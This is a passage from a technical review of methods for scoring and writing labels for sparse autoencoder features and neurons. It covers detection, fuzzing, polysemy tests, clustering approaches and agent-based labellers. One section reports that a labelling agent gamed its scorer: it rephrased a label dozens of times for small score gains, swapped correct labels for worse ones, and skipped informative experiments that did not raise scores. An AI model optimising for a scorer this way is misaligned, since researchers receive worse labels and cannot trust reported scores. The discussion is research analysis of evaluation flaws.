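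The simplest assumption is that passages activating a single-concept feature look alike. In intruder detection, one of the methods in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the evaluator reads several activating passages and one inactive passage, and tries to identify the inactive one. If a question uses four activating passages for the feature about cats and tax law, there is a 41% chance that exactly one is about tax law, and the evaluator may pick that one by mistake. Mixing concepts therefore lowers the score, but so does any pattern the evaluator fails to notice. If all four passages come from the same range of activation, the test could also miss a feature that responds to different concepts in different ranges. Across 56 features, people's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so tests with and without labels agree only in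 part.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, use the SAE's other features to decide whether inputs are alike. They tested the idea on image models. An image that activates a feature for bird wings should often activate features for beaks and feathers too. If B₁ and B₂ are the sets of features that are active on two images, the similarity is

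|B₁ ∩ B₂| / (|B₁ ∩ B₂| + α|B₁ \ B₂| + β|B₂ \ B₁|),

where B₁ \ B₂ contains the features that are active only on the first image. They set α and β to 1, which makes this the intersection over union of the two sets. A feature's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

For the feature about cats and tax law, two random active passages share a subject with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If passages on the same subject have a similarity of 0.30 and passages on different subjects 0.05, the feature scores 0.58 × 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.05 ≈ 0.20. A feature for cats alone would score 0.30. But a feature for commas alone might also score 0.20, because commas occur in all sorts of text, and a feature that responds to both recipes and oven temperatures could score highly, because the two occur together. The score therefore measures how consistent a feature's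 contexts are, which is not quite the same as whether it has one concept.

Scores from different SAEs are also hard to compare, because the similarity between two images depends on how many features are active. If ten features are active on every image, two images that share only the feature under test have a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features, it is 1/127, or less than 0.01. Filus and Pokuciński report higher scores for one type of SAE when only ten features are active, and this effect may explain some of the difference.

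The Tversky score is meant to replace an earlier score that compares images with an embedding model. The earlier score depends heavily on which model is used. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP, one such model, but 0.07 with DINOv3, so features look more coherent with CLIP. In one example, a feature mixes islands with musical instruments, and another mixes animals, textures, boats and food. Their Tversky scores are 0.12 and 0.05. Their embedding scores were both about 0.3, with the second slightly higher.

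Tests with polysemous words use differences in meaning that are already known. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. In the other half, it has different meanings, such as outer space and the space between someone's teeth. The SAE passes if its most active feature on the word is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs.

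SAEs sometimes fail to separate such meanings. *MetaSAEs* describes one feature that merges edible cookies with browser cookies, and another that merges the "too" of "too hot" with the "too" of "me too". The choice of score matters in the test by Minegishi and colleagues. An SAE that activated features at random would nearly always have different top features for different meanings, so it would get the best possible result on the half of the test that compares different meanings. An SAE with one feature per word, whatever its meaning, would still have an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is safer because it would be about 0.5 for both SAEs.

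The test assumes that the most active feature represents the word's meaning, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. It also checks only whether a feature mixes meanings of the same word. A feature that responds to both outer space and tax law would pass, because the two meanings of "space" would still activate different features. A feature that responds to the word "space" in every sense would fail, although some researchers might count the word as one concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared words can confound measures of superposition in general.

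Researchers can compare a feature's activations across groups of texts already sorted by concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) does this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is larger the less two distributions overlap. A feature can score high and still respond to more than one concept. If it were always strongly active on texts about cats and weakly active on texts about tax law, the two distributions would not overlap at all.

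*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses only the model's weights, without any input text. It finds the ten next tokens that a feature makes most likely and checks whether they are similar in spelling and meaning, as "http", "HTTP" and "https" are. It also checks whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. These checks can identify a feature with one clear effect on the output, but two unrelated kinds of input could trigger that effect. A feature for a broad subject might fail the checks because it makes many different words more likely.

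Other measures score the whole SAE. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories written with GPT-4.1, each pair about the same subject. It averages every feature's activation over each story and takes the largest difference between the two stories for any feature. It adds a similar measure of how far the pair's activations are from the average for all subjects, then subtracts a penalty for having many active features. One feature that separates the stories well can therefore raise the score even if the others are mixed. Its ranking of SAEs had a correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's scores, but those scores come from labels, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the features have one concept each.

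## What is gained and lost by making a label more specific?

Replacing the vague label "text about home life, pets and money" with "text about cats" gains precision but loses the passages about tax law. Replacing it with "cats or tax law" can provide both precision and coverage, but this label is longer, and a reader or scorer must correctly apply every added trigger or condition.

### Three labels for one feature

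Suppose the scorer applies the vague label and "text about cats" perfectly but makes some mistakes with the list. Given the list, it accepts 85% of the active passages (r = 0.85) and 5% of the inactive ones (f = 0.05), so

F1 = (2 × 0.85)/(1 + 0.85 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

The vague label scores 0.91 on the same balanced test and "text about cats" scores 0.82, as calculated earlier. The last column of the table shows the results if the scorer has the same error rates for all three labels, accepting 85% of the passages that fit a label and 5% of those that don't.

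| Label | r | f | F1 | Balanced accuracy | F1 with equal scorer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home life, pets and money | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Cats or tax law | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cats | 0.70 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The vague label has the highest F1, so a researcher who chose labels by F1 would keep it. But the list's precision in the corpus is about three times as high (1.7% against 0.5%), even with the scorer's mistakes.

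This result depends mainly on the assumption that the scorer makes mistakes only with the list. If it made as many with the vague label, the list would win easily. The result also depends on using random negatives, since harder ones would mostly lower the vague label's score. The margin is also small, and the list would come first if the scorer recognised 88% of the active passages instead of 85%, or if the vague label fitted 24% of inactive text instead of 20%. The two labels are tied on balanced accuracy.

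So it matters whether real scorers do worse with more detailed labels.

### Expert labels with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic and human labels in a research programme in autumn 2025. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, on an SAE with about 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the automatic labels and scored both kinds.

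They first define a good label as one that accounts for most of the feature's activity in one or two short sentences, holds up against edge cases and weaker activations, has clear boundaries, and mentions any clear effect on the model's output. Of Delphi's labels for the first 50 features, 19 (38%) failed at least one of these criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the text that activates the feature when the feature's effect on the next word was the better explanation. Three were unclear or wordy, including one that used 89 words to list days of the week and time expressions. The other two were factually wrong, and one of them described "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

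Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix such failures. It could look at weaker activations, write its own test sentences, and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. For a feature that seemed to be about video, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the feature responds to recorded evidence rather than video in general. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, compared with less than a cent for EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline.

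They also asked interpretability researchers to label features by hand, with similar tools. For the 27 features with all three kinds of label, the average scores were:

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

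The embedding score measures how close a label is in meaning to the passages. In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the experts' detection score of 58% with averages of all three scores for the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%), which exaggerates the gap.

The gap is large for some features. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label for the same feature, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

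The agent had learned what the scorer rewarded. For one feature, it hypothesized that the feature was polysemantic and tested four theories over five rounds. It then rephrased the label 45 times, trying to improve the score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. On other features, it found a correct label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. It seldom amplified features, the best way to discover their effects on output, because the results did not raise detection or fuzzing scores.

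### Was the scorer wrong, or were the experts?

Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the expert labels were better and that the scorer penalised them for the qualifications they contained. The labels may instead have been unclear or wrong.

The "so far" case supports their view. The expert's label only adds phrases to Delphi's, so every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. A scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many active passages with the expert's label, and could lose points only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". Suppose the detection score is accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, and that both labels were tested on the same passages. Let r and f be the shares of active and inactive passages that the scorer accepts. Delphi's score of 97.5% then means that r − f = 0.95, so r is at least 0.95. The expert's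 score of 59% means that r − f = 0.18, which would require an f of at least 0.77 if r is no lower than before. More than three-quarters of the inactive passages would then have to contain one of the added phrases, which is very implausible, so the scorer must have misapplied the expert's label.

But the expert's wording may have contributed to the mistake. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" within the longer phrases, and on "to" within "to date". Almost any passage contains "to", so a careless scorer could accept nearly everything. "The phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" would have been easier to apply. The example also shows how scoring can discourage adding phrases to a label. Delphi's short label already scored 97.5%, so the extra phrases could raise the score by at most 2.5 points, however accurate they were, but they lowered it by 38.

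The label for another feature, which described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, may simply have been poor. It scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score about 50%. When Chen shuffled labels among features, one scorer's balanced accuracy on detection fell from 0.80 to 0.50. A score well below 50% on a balanced test means that the label led the scorer to pick the wrong passages, perhaps because it picked text that looked odd. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand, but people who test a label by hand may choose sentences that suit it.

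In a third case, an expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The expert may well have been right about what the feature does, but detection tests how well a label identifies the passages that activate it. To use the expert's label, the scorer would have to guess what the model predicts will come next.

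The experts' labels nearly tied with the others on the embedding score, so they were probably about the right subject. Embedding models are worse at checking conditions and exceptions, where the expert labels differed most from Delphi's.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the experts' poor results on the 27 features. If all three methods were equally likely to win on each feature, the experts would win one or none in about one of every 4,000 such studies. The agent did slightly worse than Delphi, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Scores for single features are also unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples from the same corpus, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores on one model and 7% on another.

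Relying on one model is a more serious limitation, since Haiku may apply labels in its own style more easily. *DECODE* warns of such a bias when the explainer and scorer are the same model, although yes-or-no tests should reduce it. A useful check would be to have people who did not write the expert labels apply them to the same passages. If they did well where Haiku failed, the problem would be the scorer.

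When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels, the scores of individual features stayed fairly consistent on detection and simulation, but not on fuzzing. A paraphrase adds no new conditions, so this does not show how well scorers handle more detailed labels. Compact formats may help with complicated conditions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) writes labels in a small structured language instead of prose. These labels were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions, even though the explainer and scorer were given only a brief introduction to the language and a few examples.

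Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves limit how high the scores can go. They measured how much of a feature's activity came from its most common token. For the five features where this share was at least half, the best of the three labels scored 91.6% on average. For the five where it was under a tenth, the best scored 76.7%. Features with more varied triggers seem harder to label. But neither Delphi nor the agent had reached the limit, because a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both.

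Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report better results from an agent that revises labels. For each candidate label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then ranks the candidates on seven measures. After up to four revisions, a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that ran the agent. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time if the original and four revisions were equally good.

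The individual examples are more convincing. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was informal French, and all ranked above the original. The more specific labels probably scored better because similar texts that didn't activate the feature showed that the original label was missing this condition.

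### When no wording is precise enough

Even a label that is as specific as possible can predict a feature's activity poorly, because the feature itself may respond inconsistently to similar text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature activates on new text that resembles its activating examples, which they call the feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity amounts to the precision of a label that fits all such text and no other text.

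GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short activating examples for each feature, ten of them from the strongest activations, with the active tokens marked but without a label. It then wrote ten new texts with the same consistent traits and about the same variety. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

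Most features had high sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million features. But some features with excellent labels had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 in one of the largest SAEs, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne incorrectly cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

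The failures don't seem to come from badly written texts. People compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with its real examples, and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", compared with 83% for genuine activating examples. People could not see what separates the active texts from the inactive ones, so they could not have put it in a label. Absorption is one possible cause of the failures.

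These averages cover only the easier features, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare in their sample of two million tokens and those that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. This excluded 51% of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. Each feature was also tested on only ten texts, so one with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance.

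Sensitivity does not show whether a feature is mixed either. If the examples for the feature that responds to cats and tax law include both subjects, GPT-4.1-mini can write texts about both, and the feature could activate on all of them.

Writing texts from a label tests it more directly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In one set of Gemma-2 SAEs, about 57% of labels based on activating examples passed, compared with 67% of labels that also drew on the feature's effect on output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that this test favors longer labels, because they give the language model more chances to include a word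 that activates the feature. So detail that lowers a label's detection score might raise its score on this test.

### Which label for which use?

Someone searching for features about a topic most needs labels that cover everything a feature responds to. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features by similarity to the text of their labels. A search for "tax law" would probably miss a feature that responds to cats and tax law if its label were "text about cats", and might rank it low if its label were "text about home life, pets and money". "Cats or tax law" is the best label for this search, and wrong matches do little harm because the user can read the examples. Users can also find the feature without relying on its label by running their own text about taxes through the model and seeing which features activate.

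Monitoring needs more than coverage. Suppose an operator uses this feature as an alarm for text about tax law. The label "cats or tax law" shows that some alarms will be about cats, and adding the proportions would show that 70% of them will be, while the label "tax law" would hide this. But no label shows how much text about tax law the feature misses. If the corpus contains 2,000 passages about tax law and the feature is active on 300 of them, it catches only 15%. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a feature for harmful requests, which may respond to only some of them. An operator would have to use separate examples of the concept to measure how much the feature misses.

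The right label can also depend on the alarm's threshold. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is strongly active on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. "The Golden Gate Bridge" would be a good label if the threshold is high, but "San Francisco landmarks" would be better if any activity triggers the alarm.

Someone who intervenes on a feature, for example by amplifying it while the model writes, needs a label that describes its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about business competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". To test labels, they gave a judge a feature's label and three sets of text, and asked which set the model had written with that feature amplified. For one set of Gemma-2 SAEs, labels based on activating examples led to the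 right choice 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the words a feature promotes did so about 56% of the time. Short labels may be easier to match to the text in this test.

A label that accurately describes a feature's input can be a poor guide to intervention. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features closely tied to their input words rarely had a strong, coherent effect on output. Amplifying a feature for the word "primary" did nothing at low strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on output, a benchmark score for interventions rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another.

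Switching off the feature that responds to cats and tax law to stop a model from discussing taxes might also change what it writes about cats. Users could miss this side effect if the label mentioned only tax law, while a label that lists both topics at least shows them what to check.

Finally, a label that is too broad may not identify which feature to monitor or change. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand, usually in three words or fewer. 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Detection cannot reveal this overlap because it tests each label on one feature at a time. McCann proposes a test in which a judge uses the label to distinguish text that activates only the chosen feature from text that activates only a similar one. If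 both features respond to plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" would do no better than guessing. But the count overstates how often features share a label within any single SAE, because the features come from two models and many layers, and several layers may each need their own feature for plural nouns.

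## Can explainers find and report several meanings?

An explainer can write "cats or tax law" only if it is given examples of both subjects and distinguishes between them. Some methods sort a feature's activating examples into groups and label each group. Others have the explainer propose several hypotheses and test each on new text. Either approach can give a mixed feature a label for each meaning, but it can also give several labels to a feature that has one meaning or none.

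### Sorting the examples first

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* groups a feature's examples by meaning before labeling them. PRISM runs 512-token excerpts from a web corpus through the model and averages the feature's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%, which are more varied than the few strongest. It sorts these into five clusters using an embedding model and k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of groups. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most active excerpts, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label.

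Each feature gets five labels. To measure how mixed the feature is, the researchers embed the labels and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. A low average suggests that the feature responds to several concepts rather than one.

If a feature often responds to both cats and tax law, some clusters should be about cats and others about tax law, and no label has to cover both. But the sampling works well only if the feature is active in at least 1% of excerpts. The feature in the earlier example is active in 0.1% of passages, so about 900 of its 1,000 excerpts wouldn't activate it, and the clusters would mostly reflect the topics of unrelated web text.

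To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that include the label's concept. The score is an AUC, here the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a control text does. The researchers tested about 60 features per model. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85 and the mean of all five was 0.65. The single labels that Bills and colleagues published for these neurons averaged 0.64. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best label averaged 0.71 and the mean was 0.52. For SAE features, the best label averaged 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma, no better than single labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (0.57 and 0.58).

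The low SAE scores may come partly from the scoring formula, which counts only the pairs in which the matching text has the higher activation. A tie therefore counts as a loss. Suppose a feature is completely inactive in a share z of both the matching and the control texts. A label that carries no information then has an expected score of

(1 − z²)/2,

which is 0.42 if z = 0.4. The mean score for Gemma's SAE features was 0.43, so it might reflect many ties rather than labels that are worse than guesses. It also means that SAE features and neurons are hard to compare on this score.

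### How much of the best score is luck?

Picking the best of five labels raises the score even if all five are worthless. Suppose worthless labels are equally likely to score anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. They average 0.50, but the best of five averages 0.3 + 0.4 × 5/6 ≈ 0.63. A fair comparison must also give the alternative five attempts.

The researchers ran two controls on GPT-2 XL. In one, they replaced the activating excerpts with random sentences and shuffled these into clusters, so the sentences in a cluster were unrelated. In the other, they gave each neuron labels that PRISM had written for other neurons. They also varied the number of clusters.

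| Labels for each GPT-2 XL neuron | Best label | Mean of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single cluster | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Five | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Ten | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five, from unrelated sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Five, from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

PRISM's labels carry information about the neurons, since the best of them clearly beat the best control labels, which came from unrelated sentences. But the best control labels still beat guessing by about half as much as PRISM's best labels did (0.18 versus 0.35), and they outscored the older single labels, 0.68 to 0.64.

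A single PRISM label scored 0.75, so much of the improvement over the older labels does not come from reporting several meanings. It may come from a newer explainer or a wider choice of excerpts. Moving from one cluster to five raised the best score by 0.10 and lowered the mean by the same amount. If the five clusters usually matched five real triggers, all five labels should score well. The lower mean suggests that many of the extra labels describe the topic of a cluster's excerpts but not what activates the neuron.

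The best score also reflects only one of the five labels, so a neuron with one accurate label and four invented ones gets the same result as a neuron with five accurate labels. A better test of the whole set would measure how many activating excerpts fit at least one label, and whether each label fits some excerpts that the others don't.

The scores also depend on which model writes the test texts. With Qwen3 32B in place of Gemini, PRISM's best label averaged 0.58, its mean was 0.53, and the older labels scored 0.54. The researchers conclude that PRISM stays ahead whichever model writes the texts. This holds for the best label, but the mean was slightly below the older labels' score with all three alternative models they tried.

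The shuffled clusters also test abstention. The researchers expected the explainer to find no coherent description for them, but it still produced labels that they could score. They had prompted it to find the common pattern and look for "overarching concepts", without the option to answer that there was none, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemini would have declined if it could. It does show that a fluent label is not evidence of a pattern, and that a lenient score can make such a label look acceptable.

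Gemini seems to have found no pattern in some real clusters either, judging by their labels. One label lists the health benefits of avocado, colour testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and the identification of reptile parasites, among other things. A pipeline could treat a list like this as a reason to divide the cluster again or to report nothing.

### Splitting the explanation instead

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits up the explainer's drafts rather than the examples. GPT-4o first reads a neuron's strongest excerpts and writes broad drafts that include every plausible trigger. It then breaks the drafts into sentences with one condition each, such as "This neuron activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments." An embedding model and HDBSCAN then group similar sentences. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups tightly packed points, leaves out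 isolated ones, and doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance. The most central sentence in each group becomes a label. GPT-4o then rewrites each label for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below are across layers:

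| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score in every layer, but both versions have the same number of labels, so this comparison doesn't test whether several labels predict a neuron better than one. Rewriting also chooses among up to 40 candidates by score, so if the final score comes from the same texts, some of the gain is luck. It could also exploit quirks of the scorer, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did.

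Liu and colleagues compare their labels with existing single descriptions of five Llama neurons, but give no scores. One neuron, according to its existing description, responds to the names of certain American cities, often with a university or state mentioned nearby. NeuronScope gives it three labels: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each category contains the one before it, so the neuron counts as having three meanings even though a mention of Rolla would fit all three.

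The count can also leave out a meaning. For another neuron, one of GPT-4o's drafts describes activation on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". The six final labels are all about programming code, and three of them concern comments or the "#" sign. If calculation was a real trigger, the method missed it while counting comments three times.

These problems arise because the clusters contain GPT-4o's sentences rather than the excerpts. The number of meanings partly reflects how many ways GPT-4o described the neuron, so longer drafts could be one reason Llama's count is twice as high as the others. HDBSCAN chooses the number of groups, but Liu and colleagues let a group be as small as two sentences, which makes a high count more likely. A simple check would be to assign each activating excerpt to the labels it fits and merge labels that fit the same excerpts.

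Grouping the excerpts would also make the scores easier to interpret. Both labels are correct for the feature about cats and tax law, but over a whole corpus the correlation is about 0.84 for "cats", as calculated earlier, and 0.55 (√0.3) for "tax law". Revising the "tax law" label to raise its score would therefore favour adding cats to it. Scoring each label only on its own excerpts and on inactive text would remove this incentive.

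### Agents that test rival hypotheses

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets the explainer, GPT-5, run experiments. GPT-5 reads the ten examples that most strongly activate an SAE feature and writes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. It then writes a text to test each hypothesis, runs the text through the model under study and measures the feature's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewords it or tries another text. It can accept several hypotheses, and if these do not overlap, the final description is supposed to list them all.

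Testing can correct a label that is too broad. Neuronpedia describes one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". When GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed inactive, and the final description names only "can't". Neuronpedia describes another feature as responding to mentions of locks and synchronisation in multithreaded code. GPT-5 confirmed this in several programming languages and found that a sentence about locking a door had no effect.

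Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models, 120 in total. They had a language model write sentences from each description and counted how many activated the feature to at least half its maximum in the ten starting examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, 59% of the sentences written from SAGE's descriptions did so, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. The average simulation scores were closer, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. A narrow label has an advantage on the first measure, as it does in other tests on generated text, and neither measure tests whether a second meaning is real.

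Han and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 features ended up with several accepted hypotheses. Their examples mark a first and a second meaning in different colours, but the second is often not a separate meaning. For the feature about locks in code, the second is that everyday uses of "lock" have no effect. For a feature that responds to "terrestrial", it is weak activity on "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. A clearer example of several meanings is a feature that responds to "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". These words have similar letters, but "Amsterdam" and "hamster" do not activate the feature, so a simple spelling rule would not explain its responses.

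An agent can test only the hypotheses it generates. If a feature responds to both cats and tax law but its ten strongest examples are all about cats, GPT-5 will probably not write a text about tax law, and its tests on cats will succeed. Starting with one hypothesis from each of PRISM's clusters would give the agent a wider range of hypotheses to test. Simply asking for more hypotheses seems to help little. In one test, raising the number from 5 to 15 increased the simulation score from 0.648 to 0.667.

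Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, which revises labels over several rounds, has an explicit rule for reporting more than one meaning. It marks a feature as polysemantic if at least two candidate labels score well, a judge model rates them as different in meaning, and neither is at least as good as the other on all seven measures. It then reports all of them with their evidence. In one example, the labels were "Coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research.

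The evidence was much stronger for the code label than for the medical label. Texts written for the code label activated the feature about 13 standard deviations more than control texts did. For the medical label, the difference was about one standard deviation and not statistically significant (p = 0.064). The labels' overall scores were still close because the agent averages their ranks on the seven measures, and a rank shows which label did better but not by how much.

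Two labels can also score equally well because the tests don't distinguish between them. To find out whether both are true, the agent would need texts that fit only one label, such as code with no medical content and medical text with no code. If both kinds activate the feature, it is mixed. If only the code does, the medical label is wrong. If neither does but medical code does, the feature requires both at once. These tests need few texts and are cheap. With GPT-4o-mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's whole procedure costs about $0.006 per feature, which is 34 times as much as a one-step label but only about $6,000 for a million features.

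### When one concept gets five labels

PRISM divides every feature's excerpts into five clusters, even if the feature responds only to cats. The labels for such a feature might be about vets, breeds, cat food, kittens and lost pets. The researchers argue that these labels would be similar, so the similarity score would show that the feature has one concept.

But the similarity score also depends on how the clusters are split between subjects. Suppose two labels on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8 and two on different subjects 0.2. If the feature for cats and tax law gets four clusters about cats and one about tax law, six of the ten pairs of labels share a subject, and the average is 0.56. With three clusters about cats and two about tax law, four pairs share a subject and the average is 0.44. Another embedding model would change both averages, and no single value separates features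 with one concept from features with several.

Similar labels are not necessarily accurate. Gemma's SAE features had the most similar labels of any group in the study but the lowest mean AUC. Dissimilar labels are also not clear evidence that a feature is mixed. For Llama's neurons, labels of the same neuron were often hardly more similar than labels drawn from different neurons, which the researchers take as a sign that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse things. But the mean AUC of these labels was 0.52, so many of them may be wrong, and wrong labels would look diverse too.

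An embedding model also compares subject matter, but a feature may respond to something else, such as spelling. One of PRISM's labels for an SAE feature in GPT-2 Small describes a person's name containing "ib", and another names International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis. "IBM" and "fibrosis" also contain "ib", so the feature may have a single trigger. This kind of confusion seems to be common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that, in tests on words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word rather than involving different concepts.

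The main example in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* has a similar weakness. Earlier work had described a GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM gives it three labels, each with an AUC of at least 0.98: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. However, stories about personal experiences are full of "a" and "an", and many phrases about time contain one of them, such as "a week". A neuron that responded only to indefinite articles could therefore score highly on all three labels. Testing the neuron on personal stories written without "a" or "an" would show whether it also responds to personal experiences.

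In a small sample, people's judgements broadly agree with PRISM's similarity scores. An early version of the paper used six features and one annotator, who was also a co-author. A later version used eight features and seven outside annotators, who labelled all five clusters for each feature and rated how similar their own labels were. Their ratings averaged 0.40 for a feature that PRISM scored 0.30, and 0.80 and 0.90 for two features that PRISM also scored highly. But the annotators worked from PRISM's clusters, so they could not show whether five was the right number of clusters or whether the feature responded to what the clusters had in common.

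Image researchers have had the same problem. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers that work through intermediate concepts, found that an existing polysemanticity score was high for every model, which contradicted user studies.

### Choosing the number of meanings, including none

One way to avoid a fixed number is to group examples by what caused the activation instead of by subject. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for image models. If w is the list of a unit's weights and q the activity of the earlier units that feed into it, their contributions are

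c = w ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Bağcı and colleagues compute c for the image regions that activate a unit most strongly, scale each list to the same length and cluster the lists with HDBSCAN. They then replace the unit with one subunit per cluster, with weights chosen so that the subunits always add up to the original. In the image model DINOv2, a score for how alike a unit's top images are rose from 36 to about 65, and the model's output stayed the same.

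This could help with the feature for "ib", because the same earlier units might detect those letters in "IBM" and in "fibrosis". But it assumes that different concepts reach a unit by different routes. If an earlier unit responds to both cats and tax law, the two arrive by the same route and are not separated. Dogs and cats may reach a unit that responds to pets in general by different routes, and so get separate labels. Whether that is a mistake depends on how detailed the labels are meant to be.

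Researchers can also check whether clusters are well separated before labelling them. The usual measure is the silhouette. If an example's average distance is a from the others in its own cluster and b from those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

(b − a)/max(a, b).

The average silhouette score is close to 1 for a clear division and close to 0 for an arbitrary one, so a method could split a feature's examples only if the average passes a threshold. *CBM-Bench* proposes a replacement polysemanticity score based on silhouettes and reports it for a range of thresholds. For text, well-separated subjects would still not prove that a feature has separate triggers, because a feature for commas might have distinct clusters about law, cooking and sport.

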